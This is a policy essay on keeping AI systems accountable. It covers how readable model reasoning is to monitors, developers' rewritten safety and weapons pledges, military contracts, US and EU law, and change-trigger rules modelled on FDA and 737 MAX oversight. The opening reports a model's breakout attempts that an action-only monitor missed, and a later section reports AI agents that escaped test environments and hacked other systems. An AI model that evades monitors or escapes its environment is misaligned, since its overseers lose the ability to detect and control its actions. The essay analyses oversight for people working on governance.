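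Watching a model's actions is not yet an adequate substitute for reading its reasoning. In AISI's weakest simulated test environment, a monitor that saw only actions missed 45% of breakout attempts by a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused even with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated actions.

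Developers may be able to restore some of the monitorability their models have lost. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that made reasoning more informative to monitors, including in models whose monitorability had already declined. It is not yet known whether the improvement survives further training.

### What developers have promised

OpenAI has made the most specific promise. In a study of how well models can control their reasoning text, Korbak, Carroll and colleagues referred to the company's "ongoing commitment" not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the reasoning of its frontier models. Pachocki used softer wording, writing that OpenAI has "strived to maintain" this rule. The table also includes statements by Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which Davies and Bearman quote, and the Frontier Model Forum's recommendations.

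| Source of the statement | What it covers | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No direct training pressure on reasoning text | A commitment, which OpenAI has already broken by accident |
| OpenAI | Publishing test results on monitorability with new frontier models | A stated plan, which OpenAI followed for GPT-6 Astra |
| Anthropic | Sharing architecture details with outside evaluators | It would "generally seek" to do so if they are highly relevant to risk |
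| Google DeepMind | Giving outsiders access to raw reasoning | It may do so if this is proportionate |
| Frontier Model Forum | Preferring designs that need written reasoning | "All else equal", and until other methods give similar insight |

None of these statements is binding, and only the Forum's recommendation directly concerns the choice of architecture. OpenAI could keep its promise about training pressure and still release a model that does most of its reasoning without words.

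Outsiders would also have trouble telling whether a company had kept its promise. In May 2026, OpenAI's customers could see only summaries of a model's reasoning, and several of Anthropic's most capable models left the reasoning out by default, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). OpenAI had a good reason to hide the reasoning of its first reasoning model, which was mainly to avoid pressure to make the text presentable. But hiding the reasoning also prevents the public from seeing if it becomes less informative.

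Davies and Bearman therefore want qualified outsiders to have access to the raw text and relevant details of the architecture. They checked what the three companies disclose against five indicators, one for each condition. All three fully reported how much reading the reasoning helps a monitor, but only partly reported the other four. Publicity alone may not be enough, since OpenAI released Astra even after its disclosure about the model drew wide criticism, including from a US senator.

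### Whether anyone has to be told

Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send the EU's AI Office a report by the time a model goes on the market. TNW says that the report covers the developer's evaluations, its safety measures and outside evaluators' findings, and that OpenAI has signed the code in full. A developer that had measured a fall in monitorability would presumably have to include the result.

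That duty to report on a model is different from a duty to give notice that its reasoning has become less readable. The report must also contain five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. But as TNW points out, when a model stops reasoning in text, only its inputs and outputs remain to be read. A report due at market launch may also come late for a new architecture, because a company can use the model internally first.

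Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would have companies publish externally verified figures for the opaque serial depth of all models near the frontier, including internal ones. Outsiders would also review the evidence on monitorability about every six months, and a new design that greatly increased the depth could trigger an additional review. The verifiers might not need to see the architecture if they could interview employees and if employees had a way to report false claims. This is still a proposal, and it would rely on companies to adopt it.

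### Could a promise block better designs?

A promise to keep reasoning in text might rule out designs that are more efficient or safer. Coconut offered a better trade-off between accuracy and efficiency than written reasoning on the problems its designers tested. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of process supervision, in which developers grade a model's individual reasoning steps. This might make models safer but could require developers to shape the reasoning text through training, which OpenAI has promised not to do. A strict promise of that kind might also rule out training that makes reasoning more informative.

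This conflict arose in practice with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI found it less monitorable than its predecessor but better aligned, with about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour across more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks. A promise never to release a less monitorable model would have prevented its release. However, fewer flags can mean either that a model misbehaves less or that its monitors detect less of its misbehaviour. OpenAI had other evidence of better alignment, but such results are harder to trust when a model is less monitorable.

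The best reply is that a promise can protect people's ability to monitor a model without prescribing a design. Under a proposal by Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind, summarised by Davies and Bearman, developers could move away from written reasoning if they first showed that this had not made the model harder to monitor. Such a promise would still allow many efficient designs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' automatic calculator gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, the type DeepSeek used, and 11,268 for a conventional model with a similar number of active parameters. The two models differed in other ways, but the result suggests that a more efficient design can also leave less room for hidden reasoning.

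This answers the objection about blocked designs fairly well. Deciding what counts as readable is harder, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit that they have no clean definition. A limit on depth would also fail to cover models that get better at reasoning within the same depth, which seems to be part of what is happening. To cover this, a promise would have to limit what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and if pretraining keeps improving that ability, a developer might be able to comply only by holding models back. Pachocki seems willing to accept this. He wrote that confidence in safety has to constrain further scaling, and called for "widely mandated safety bars" that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

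## What written constraints do and how they fail

Developers' promises to keep their models' reasoning readable are company policy, which a company can drop whenever it likes. Contracts and laws are harder to drop, but they work only if someone notices a breach, has the right to act on it and obtains an effective remedy.

| Form | Who writes it | Who can change it | Who can detect a breach | Who can enforce it | Usual remedy |
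|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The company | The company | Mostly its own staff | The company | Internal correction, bad publicity |
| Contract | Supplier and customer | Both, by agreement | Whichever of them can see how the product is used | Supplier and customer | Money, or ending the contract |
| Rule against false statements | Legislature | Legislature | Anyone who knows the facts behind the statement | A regulator or attorney general | A fine, or an order to stop misleading people |
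| Statute on conduct | Legislature | Legislature | Inspectors and whistleblowers | Regulators, prosecutors and courts | Fines, or an order to withdraw the product |

### Policies that their authors rewrote

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited weapons development and "military and warfare" uses. On 10 January the company published a version that no longer mentioned military use, and two days later The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported the deletion. The new version still banned using the service to harm people, and gave developing weapons as an example.

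The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* reports that, according to an OpenAI spokesperson, the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember. He would not say whether the ban on harming others excluded military use in general. OpenAI also gave a more specific reason, quoted by Verdict. It was working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and the old wording left it unclear whether the policy allowed such work. The ambiguity was a real problem, but an exception for defensive security work would have solved it without removing the ban on military use.

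Google removed a 2018 pledge from its AI principles on 4 February 2025. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) reports that the passage, titled "AI applications we will not pursue", covered weapons. It also covered surveillance. Google explained the change in a blog post by two senior executives, who described a "global competition" for leadership in AI and wanted democracies to win it, according to Fortune's *Google's AI views evolve in an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape* (2025). When the news agency AFP asked about the change, Google referred it to this post, which did not mention the old promises (Fortune, 2025).

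Anthropic explained its change at much greater length. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, it committed to pause development and deployment if its models were about to reach a more dangerous level of ability before it had adequate safeguards, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. On 24 February 2026 it replaced this with a policy that no longer commits it to pause regardless of what competitors do. In announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

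- Tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, and by the time slower laboratory studies ended, more powerful models were available.
- The US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and had done little about AI safety.
- One company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. A RAND report called the strictest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

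Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a serious argument, because a pause by one company might not make the world safer. But Anthropic had recognised in 2023 that it might not be able to meet the later requirements alone, and its promise to pause depended on the hope that governments would be helping by then.

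Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable model, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong case for safety. Neither promise applies if a single reckless competitor keeps up with Anthropic. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause anyway (Anthropic, 2026, the policy's change log).

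The log also records a smaller change. In May 2025, the month it first activated a stricter set of safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the matching security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. The company argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of outside users. It may well have been right, but it was changing a standard that it had to meet itself.

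Still, the policy affected what Anthropic did. The company says it pushed staff to build better classifiers against chemical and biological weapons. No executive can change the policy alone, because the board has to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. But outsiders have no vote, and Anthropic doesn't have to publish a new version until the day it takes effect.

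The new policy took effect on the day Hegseth gave Amodei an ultimatum over surveillance and autonomous weapons. That week, Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause but held to its limits on those two uses, despite serious consequences. Nobody could have predicted from the texts alone which commitments would last.

### Contracts that outsiders cannot read or enforce

A supplier can't rewrite a contract alone, but the terms it agreed to may leave a lot undecided. For example, a contract might say that the customer will not use a model to choose targets "without appropriate human oversight, except where operationally necessary". A judge might eventually decide what "appropriate" and "necessary" mean, but until then the customer decides, because it is the one using the model. OpenAI's weapons clause is qualified in a different way. It applies only where some other rule requires human control.

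Negotiators use such qualifiers because they can't foresee every situation and a rigid clause may forbid something harmless. But they could write a more precise clause, such as one that requires a named officer to approve each target and keep a record of the decision.

Secrecy makes vague terms worse, because outsiders can't see which terms the parties chose. In the Pentagon contracts that The Intercept obtained, the government blacked out its descriptions of work added later, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. By September 2026, the outlet had received only one company's contract for classified networks, OpenAI's.

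Even a perfectly drafted clause is of little use to a supplier that can't tell when its customer has broken it, and a supplier may not know much more than the public about how the customer uses its product. Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war with Iran. He said he did not know, which is consistent with the court evidence that Anthropic can't see what the military types into Claude.

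People outside a contract usually can't enforce it, even if it exists to protect them. US law makes an exception for intended beneficiaries, people to whom the parties meant to give enforceable rights, but courts are reluctant to find that a government contract did this for members of the public. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), drug companies had agreed with the federal government to limit the prices they charged certain clinics. A California county that ran some of these clinics sued the companies for overcharging, and the Supreme Court refused to allow the suit, mainly because the agreements only repeated limits set by Congress, which had left enforcement to the government. A contract with negotiated terms about AI would raise a somewhat different question, but the victim of an autonomous weapon would have an even weaker connection to the contract than the clinics had.

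That leaves the supplier, whose strongest threat is usually to end the contract. This threat works best against a customer that needs the product but has no power over the supplier. The state has a great deal of power over its suppliers, as the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic showed. US courts also generally won't order the federal government to keep a contractual promise, so the supplier can usually only sue for money.

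A customer may also keep using a model after its relationship with the supplier breaks down. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that US Central Command had used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, partly to identify targets, despite Hegseth's ban on the company's products. A military that takes time to replace a model its own secretary has banned is unlikely to stop using one as soon as a supplier terminates the contract.

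### True when published, false when left online

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, can act against companies for "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning it is likely to affect their choices about a product. The FTC presumes that any express claim is material, and it doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

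In late 2019 the FTC applied this test to a claim that had gone out of date. Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had harvested the data of tens of millions of Facebook users, joined the Privacy Shield programme on 11 May 2017. The programme let American companies lawfully bring personal data from the European Union to the United States. The firm stated on its website that it took part, which was true until its certification expired a year later. It didn't renew, but left the statement online until at least 27 November 2018.

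As Phillips explains in *Opinion of the Commission*, the statement became deceptive when the certification lapsed. The FTC treated the website text as a claim the firm was still making, even though nobody had written anything new. This goes further than the English rule in *With v O'Flanagan*, which requires a seller to correct a statement only until the parties sign the contract.

The decision is weaker as a precedent because Cambridge Analytica was bankrupt and never answered the complaint, so no one argued the other side. According to the FTC, the firm also faced only an order to stop misrepresenting its privacy practices, delete the data it had collected through its Facebook app, and either protect or get rid of the data it had received under Privacy Shield.

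An earlier case against Uber involved something closer to a technical assurance, though it ended in a settlement, not a ruling. In November 2014, after reports that employees were looking up customers' data improperly, Uber said that it would monitor their access closely and continuously. It developed an automated monitoring system the next month but stopped using it within a year. According to FTC (2017), for more than nine months after that, Uber rarely monitored access. The settlement imposed no fine for this. It banned Uber from misrepresenting its monitoring and required outside audits every two years for 20 years. Each later violation could bring a penalty of up to $40,654.

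These cases suggest that a developer takes a legal risk if it leaves an outdated "cannot" on its website. But the developer can remove the risk by editing the page. Consumer-protection law can therefore make a company's description match its system without making the company keep the system as it was. Cambridge Analytica, for example, could have ended its false claim that it took part in Privacy Shield by deleting a few sentences. It would still have had to protect the data it had received under the programme, and confirm this to the Commerce Department every year, for as long as it kept the data, but those duties came from the programme's rules, not from the ban on deception.

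### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Two states have written rules specifically about what AI developers say. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) prohibits developers of the largest models from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models or about how they manage it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and must not mislead people about whether they follow it. New York adopted the same wording in the rewritten RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026).

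Both laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon,
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight, or
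- evaded the control of its developer or user.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Exception | Statements made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances | The same |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can sue | The state attorney general only | The state attorney general; the act creates no right for private citizens to sue |
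| Conflict with a federal contract | The contract prevails if the conflict is strict | No such provision |

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A million dollars is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. California's bill originally set the maximum at $10 million, but late amendments reduced it and added the good-faith exception, according to a California State Assembly analysis. In both states the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also covers developers with lower revenue, but the penalties apply only to large ones.

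### Testing an outdated "cannot"

Suppose OpenAI had put a model on a drone for the Pentagon in August 2026, while its website still said "we deploy via cloud". (There is no public evidence that it did.) The FTC could treat the website's statement as an express claim about the present that had become false. OpenAI might answer that consumers don't choose a chatbot based on where the Pentagon runs its models. The FTC would also have to decide whether to bring a case over another federal agency's contract.

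The state laws would probably not help, because both exclude "lawful activity of the federal government". That exclusion could cover an autonomous weapon strike that killed more than 50 people, which might otherwise fit the definition of catastrophic risk. It would not cover an unlawful strike, but a state attorney general would have great difficulty investigating one that involved a classified network.

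They suit a claim about biology much better. Suppose a developer writes, "Our model cannot give a novice expert-level help with a biological weapon." Its tests support this at the time, so the good-faith exception protects the developer. Six months later, users have built better tools around the model, and the developer's new tests show the claim is no longer true. If the developer repeats the claim in its next safety report, it plainly breaks the law in both states.

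If the developer just leaves the old page online, the answer is less clear. Neither law specifies whether this counts as making the statement again. The exception covers a statement that "was made in good faith", which seems to refer to the time of publication and so favours the developer. The Cambridge Analytica decision supports the opposite reading, and an attorney general would surely cite it. The developer could also avoid the question by not running new tests, and its belief in the old result might then remain reasonable for some time.

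New York's legislators did require large developers to keep some information current. Developers must file a disclosure statement with a state office, renew it whenever the information materially changes, and pay $1,000 for each day they fail to correct something false. But the statement covers matters such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts, so the duty won't cover outdated safety claims unless the office asks for more.

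An attorney general also needs to learn the facts, but a developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or national security. California therefore protects employees who report violations and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report internally. These protections cover only employees responsible for managing the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who moves a model to new hardware might not qualify and would then have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

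### Statutes that govern what developers do

California and New York also regulate conduct to some extent. A large developer has to comply with its own published framework, and the attorney general can seek the same penalties if it doesn't. If the framework says a certain model will run only in the company's data centres, moving that model elsewhere is a violation. But the developer writes the framework and can change it, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The framework therefore meets only one of the two conditions for a binding constraint, which are that an outsider can enforce it and that the company can't change it alone.

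The requirement may not cover a company's best-known promises either. Anthropic addresses these laws mainly in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

Legislators can change statutes too, but they have to do it in public. The governor of New York signed the original RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment repealed and replaced the original text.

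The European Union has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (TNW, August 2026). Evaluations let the Commission look for problems itself instead of waiting for a developer or whistleblower to report them.

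On 4 December 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI under these powers as soon as that month, after both had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. TNW reported in October that some lawyers argue the act's research exemption covers such tests. The act also excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not cover a model built only for weapons.

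Congress had not passed a comparable law by 4 December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in what else they would require:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
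- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to fixing the weaknesses of contracts. Government evaluators could see things that outsiders can't, and liability would let injured people bring a claim even if they had signed no contract.

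### What words can do that a design cannot

A rule can cover systems that nobody has built yet. SB 53 applies to any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, regardless of who develops it or how it works. A law against fully autonomous weapons could likewise cover future drones and the models that run on them. By contrast, OpenAI's cloud deployment limits only the models that OpenAI runs in the cloud.

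A rule can also determine who is to blame, and it can outlast the company that broke it. The FTC's order against Cambridge Analytica binds the firm's successors, so a buyer of its data would also take on its duties under the order. By contrast, DJI broke no rule when it removed its no-fly zones, so nobody could hold it responsible.

A design limit, on the other hand, works even if nobody checks compliance. A drone that has lost its connection can't use a model in a distant data centre, whether or not its operator knows the contract's terms. The same holds on a classified network that no journalist or judge can inspect. The limit takes effect before any harm occurs, and nobody has to prove a breach.

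Uber's monitoring system had some of these advantages because it could check employees' access to data automatically, but only while Uber kept using it. The FTC's order could make Uber maintain a privacy programme and pay outside auditors to examine it for the next 20 years, though the order itself could not check anyone's access.

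## Rules that take effect when the system changes

Under the ban on deceptive claims, a company can change its system first and correct its website afterwards. A change trigger is a written condition under which a specified change to the system immediately creates a duty to give notice, run new tests or get approval. To write one, a developer records the facts its safety claim depends on, such as which data centres its models run in. Somebody then has to monitor those facts, and the rule states what the developer must do, and by when, if one changes.

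A rule that takes effect when a system changes still allows changes to the design. Under such a rule, the builders of Ariane 5 could have reused the old software, but only after comparing its limits with the new rocket's flight path. Regulators already use such rules for medical devices and some kinds of AI.

### Change plans for medical AI

In the United States, companies need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell most medical devices that pose more than a low risk, and they generally need it again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for AI software, which a company may want to retrain several times a year. In December 2022 Congress authorised an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how it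 works for AI.

According to the earlier version of the guidance, FDA (2024), a company's plan describes the changes the company intends to make, the method it will use to develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a company's software looks for signs of stroke in scans from one brand of scanner. In its plan, the company might commit to retraining the software for two more brands and releasing the new version only if it finds at least 90% of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans. The FDA reviews the plan along with the original device. If the new version passes the test, the company can release it without asking the FDA again. If the company also wants the software to read children's scans, which the plan didn't cover, it will probably need a new submission. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* notes that the guidance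 includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new submission.

The advantage of this arrangement is that the FDA and the company agree on the tests before anyone has a new version to sell. But the company decides whether a change fits the plan, and the FDA may not review that decision until it next inspects the company. Also, only changes to the device count as a trigger. If a hospital starts treating a different group of patients, the software may become less accurate even though nobody has modified it.

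### "Substantial modification" in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to show in a conformity assessment that their systems meet the act's requirements. The act defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose, according to the definitions reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. Article 43, as reproduced on SpringLex (2024), requires a new assessment after such a change, even if the same customer keeps using the system.

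In the act's preamble, the European Commission's *Recital 128* gives "change of operating system or software architecture" as an example of a change that may affect compliance. If a recruitment company moved its model from its own servers to applicants' phones, it would therefore have to check whether the system still met the accuracy and security requirements. The preamble guides interpretation but doesn't create duties by itself.

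Under the act, if a system keeps learning after it goes on sale, changes in how it works don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them in the initial assessment. This resembles the FDA's plans, but the FDA reviews each plan itself, while the act lets the provider do its own assessment for most high-risk uses. The provider also judges, at least at first, whether a change affects compliance.

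The trigger doesn't apply to systems outside the high-risk category, and the provider has some influence over whether a system falls in that category too. One way in is to count as a "safety component". A 2026 regulation on EUR-Lex amends the definition of that term because the old definition risked covering too many systems. Whether a system has a safety function now depends on its intended purpose, "which is determined by the provider". The EU is still phasing in the high-risk rules, so there is little experience of how regulators will treat borderline changes.

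### Report updates under the EU code of practice

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable ones. The chairs who drafted the chapter said in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 providers. CSET points out that the code is voluntary. A provider that doesn't sign can show in other ways that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

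A company that signs the code must explain in its report on each model why it considers the risks acceptable, and list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. Such a list comes close to stating what a claim that a system "cannot" do something depends on. The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. The code's examples include further training, new tools, more computing time per answer, changes in how people use the model, serious incidents and better testing methods. Several of these can also invalidate an inability argument.

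If the company deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment and update the report before releasing the changed version. If it learns that an existing model is riskier than it thought, it only has to update the report within a reasonable time. It then has five business days to give the updated report to the AI Office.

| | US medical devices | EU high-risk systems | EU general-purpose models |
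|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A significant change outside the authorised plan | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new intended purpose | Anything that materially undermines the case for accepting the model's risks |
| Duty | New submission to the FDA | New conformity assessment | New risk assessment and updated report |
| Deadline | Before selling the changed device | Before the changed system goes on the market or into use | Before releasing a deliberate change, otherwise within a reasonable time; at least every six months for a company's most capable models, with exceptions |
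| Main gap | The maker decides whether a change fits its plan | The provider usually assesses itself | The provider decides what is material, and signing is optional |

The code has the broadest trigger, because new evidence can activate it even if the model stays the same. The FDA imposes the strictest duty, because a company must wait for a decision before selling a device with a significant change that its plan doesn't cover. Ideally, a developer that says its model cannot do something dangerous would face both, but none of these regimes combines them.

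### Safety cases that change with the evidence

"Materially undermined" is hard to apply if a safety case is a long document that nobody rereads. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes software that keeps the argument connected to current evidence. The approach borrows from the self-driving car industry, where the UL 4600 safety standard recommends attaching measurable indicators to the claims in a safety case. If an indicator crosses its limit, the developer knows which claim is no longer supported and which other claims depended on it.

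Suppose a developer argues that its model can't help a non-expert attack a power grid, partly because the model fails at least 95% of a set of practice tasks. Users then publish a better tool for running the model, which lowers the failure rate to 80%. The system would flag both the claim about practice tasks and the conclusion about the power grid. Somebody would have to decide whether to add safeguards, run further tests or withdraw the model.

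Cârlan and colleagues showed how this could work using Goemans and colleagues' template for cyberattacks. Their system is only partly automatic, and they stress that the original argument still has to be right. An indicator can't reveal a danger that nobody thought to measure. A flag inside a company also doesn't oblige the company to act, so a rule like the EU code's would have to require a response.

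### How the trigger failed on the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, wrong data from a sensor caused the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down repeatedly. MCAS was flight-control software that moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

Boeing originally designed MCAS to work only at high speeds, in conditions that airline flights don't normally meet, and to move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the plane handled poorly close to a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and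 Infrastructure.

The new limit made safety depend much more on how fast pilots reacted. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from American agencies and nine foreign aviation authorities, reports that the stabiliser moved at 0.27 degrees per second. MCAS would have reached its original limit in about two seconds, but could keep going for about nine under the new one. Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds, by which time the stabiliser would have moved just over 1 degree. A slower pilot would have faced no more than 0.6 degrees from each activation under the old limit but could face more than four times as much under the new one, although a given angle has less effect at low speed.

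Boeing's safety assessment did not fully reflect these changes. In the simulator, the company had tested an unintended movement of 0.6 degrees but not one of 2.5. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the certification plans and the preliminary safety assessment still did not describe the expansion to lower speeds. In 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an unintended activation in a simulator and had found the result "catastrophic". The House committee says that Boeing never told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about this test.

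Boeing had a duty to report the change, at least on paper. The project's former chief engineer told the committee that a change to MCAS would require an update to the certification plans. Boeing says it repeatedly told the FAA about the wider operating range, and that FAA staff saw the expanded system working during test flights. AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) partly supports this account. It reports that the agency's flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training said they did not.

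On the morning of 30 March 2016, Boeing's managers approved the redesign. About three hours later, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 emailed the FAA to ask if Boeing could leave MCAS out of the flight crew manual. The FAA official, who didn't know about the redesign, agreed. The committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew about the redesign.

The process also left too much to the manufacturer. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform* quotes the Transportation Department's inspector general, who found that the FAA relied on the manufacturer to identify significant changes from earlier models. Boeing didn't identify MCAS as significant, so the FAA didn't concentrate on it. In 2013 Boeing employees had agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system, noting that if they emphasised its novelty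 "there may be greater certification and training impact". The House committee accepts that the description was technically accurate. Any trigger that depends on the word "significant" gives whoever makes the change a similar incentive to play it down, because calling it minor can save them money.

The FAA was badly placed to check Boeing's work. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to the company. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, while the Boeing organisation that did certification work on the agency's behalf had about 1,500. The FAA at first kept approval of MCAS-related safety documents but later delegated that too. The Joint Authorities Technical Review does not object to delegation, provided the regulator stays closely involved.

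In a draft review after the first crash, the FAA found gaps in the information Boeing had supplied but no "noncompliances". HSToday reports that the inspector general also concluded that both sides had followed the established process. If that is right, following the existing rules more strictly would not have been enough.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that manufacturers describe any functional change as early as possible, whatever danger level they have provisionally given it. A functional change is a better trigger than the danger level, because the manufacturer sets that level using an analysis that the change may have made obsolete. This trigger might not have prevented the crashes, since an updated assessment could still have assumed that pilots would react within four seconds, and the FAA might have accepted it. But the review team believed that if the FAA had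 been involved in certifying MCAS, the design would probably have been safer.

### Redrafting the cloud-only claim

Experience with these regimes suggests how to rewrite the claim "our models cannot power autonomous weapons because they run only in the cloud". The draft below is an illustration and doesn't come from a real contract. It calls OpenAI the Developer and the Pentagon the Department. "Model" means any model the Developer has trained, including open-weight models, and any smaller model made from one.

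| Part | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| 1. Statement of fact | On 1 January 2027, every Model that the Department uses runs only in the data centres listed in Annex A. |
| 2. Promise | The Developer shall not supply a Model to the Department to run anywhere else, and the Department and its contractors shall not run one anywhere else, unless they have completed the steps in part 3. |
| 3. Notice | Before changing any fact in part 1, or letting a Model's output reach a system that guides or fires weapons, a party shall give the other party and the Inspector 90 days' notice and new test results. The change requires written approval from the other party and the Inspector. |
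| 4. Outcome | Wherever a Model runs, the Department shall not use its output to attack a target unless a named officer has first reviewed and approved that attack. No approval under part 3 can waive this rule. |
| 5. Checking | The Department shall record every such approval and every system that receives a Model's output. The Inspector may examine the records and equipment at any time, and shall publish twice a year whether parts 1, 2 and 4 are being kept. |
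| 6. Remedy | If the Inspector finds a breach, the Developer shall suspend the Models involved within 24 hours and the Department shall delete any copies it holds. The Developer does not breach this agreement by suspending them. |

The statement of fact is dated so that nobody later mistakes it for a description of the present. To write it, both sides would also have to find out whether it was true, since the Pentagon had been trying out voice control for drone swarms with OpenAI's open models. The notice requirement omits the word "significant" because of what happened with MCAS, so it will produce some notices about trivial changes, such as replacing one data centre with another.

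The Inspector must be independent of both parties and hold the necessary security clearances. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, would be a natural choice, though a contract alone couldn't make it accept the job. The main remedy is suspension, because suing the government would usually win only money.

### Three changes that test the draft

Suppose OpenAI makes a small version of its latest model and the Pentagon wants to install it on a drone. OpenAI's original sentence would become misleading, but no one would have broken a rule. Under the draft, the installation would be a breach unless the parties had given notice, supplied new tests and obtained approval. Even then, an officer would have to approve each attack, so a drone that lost its connection could strike the target it was sent to hit but could not pick a new one.

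The draft also covers a contractor that downloads an open-weight model, or trains a small model on a larger one's answers. Detecting this would be much harder, because the Inspector would have to examine the drone's software and might not recognise where the model came from. The remedy is also weaker, because OpenAI can cut off access to a model in a data centre it controls, but only the Pentagon can delete a copy on a drone. If both parties want the drone version badly enough, they can amend the contract to remove the clause, including the Inspector's power to object.

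If a cloud model directs drones over a network, the model stays in the data centre, so the statement of fact remains true and the promise about location remains unbroken. A trigger based only on where the model runs would not be activated. The draft covers this change by requiring notice before the model's output reaches a weapons system and by requiring an officer to approve each attack. Both requirements apply whether the model sends commands straight to the drones or writes a list of targets that other software passes on.

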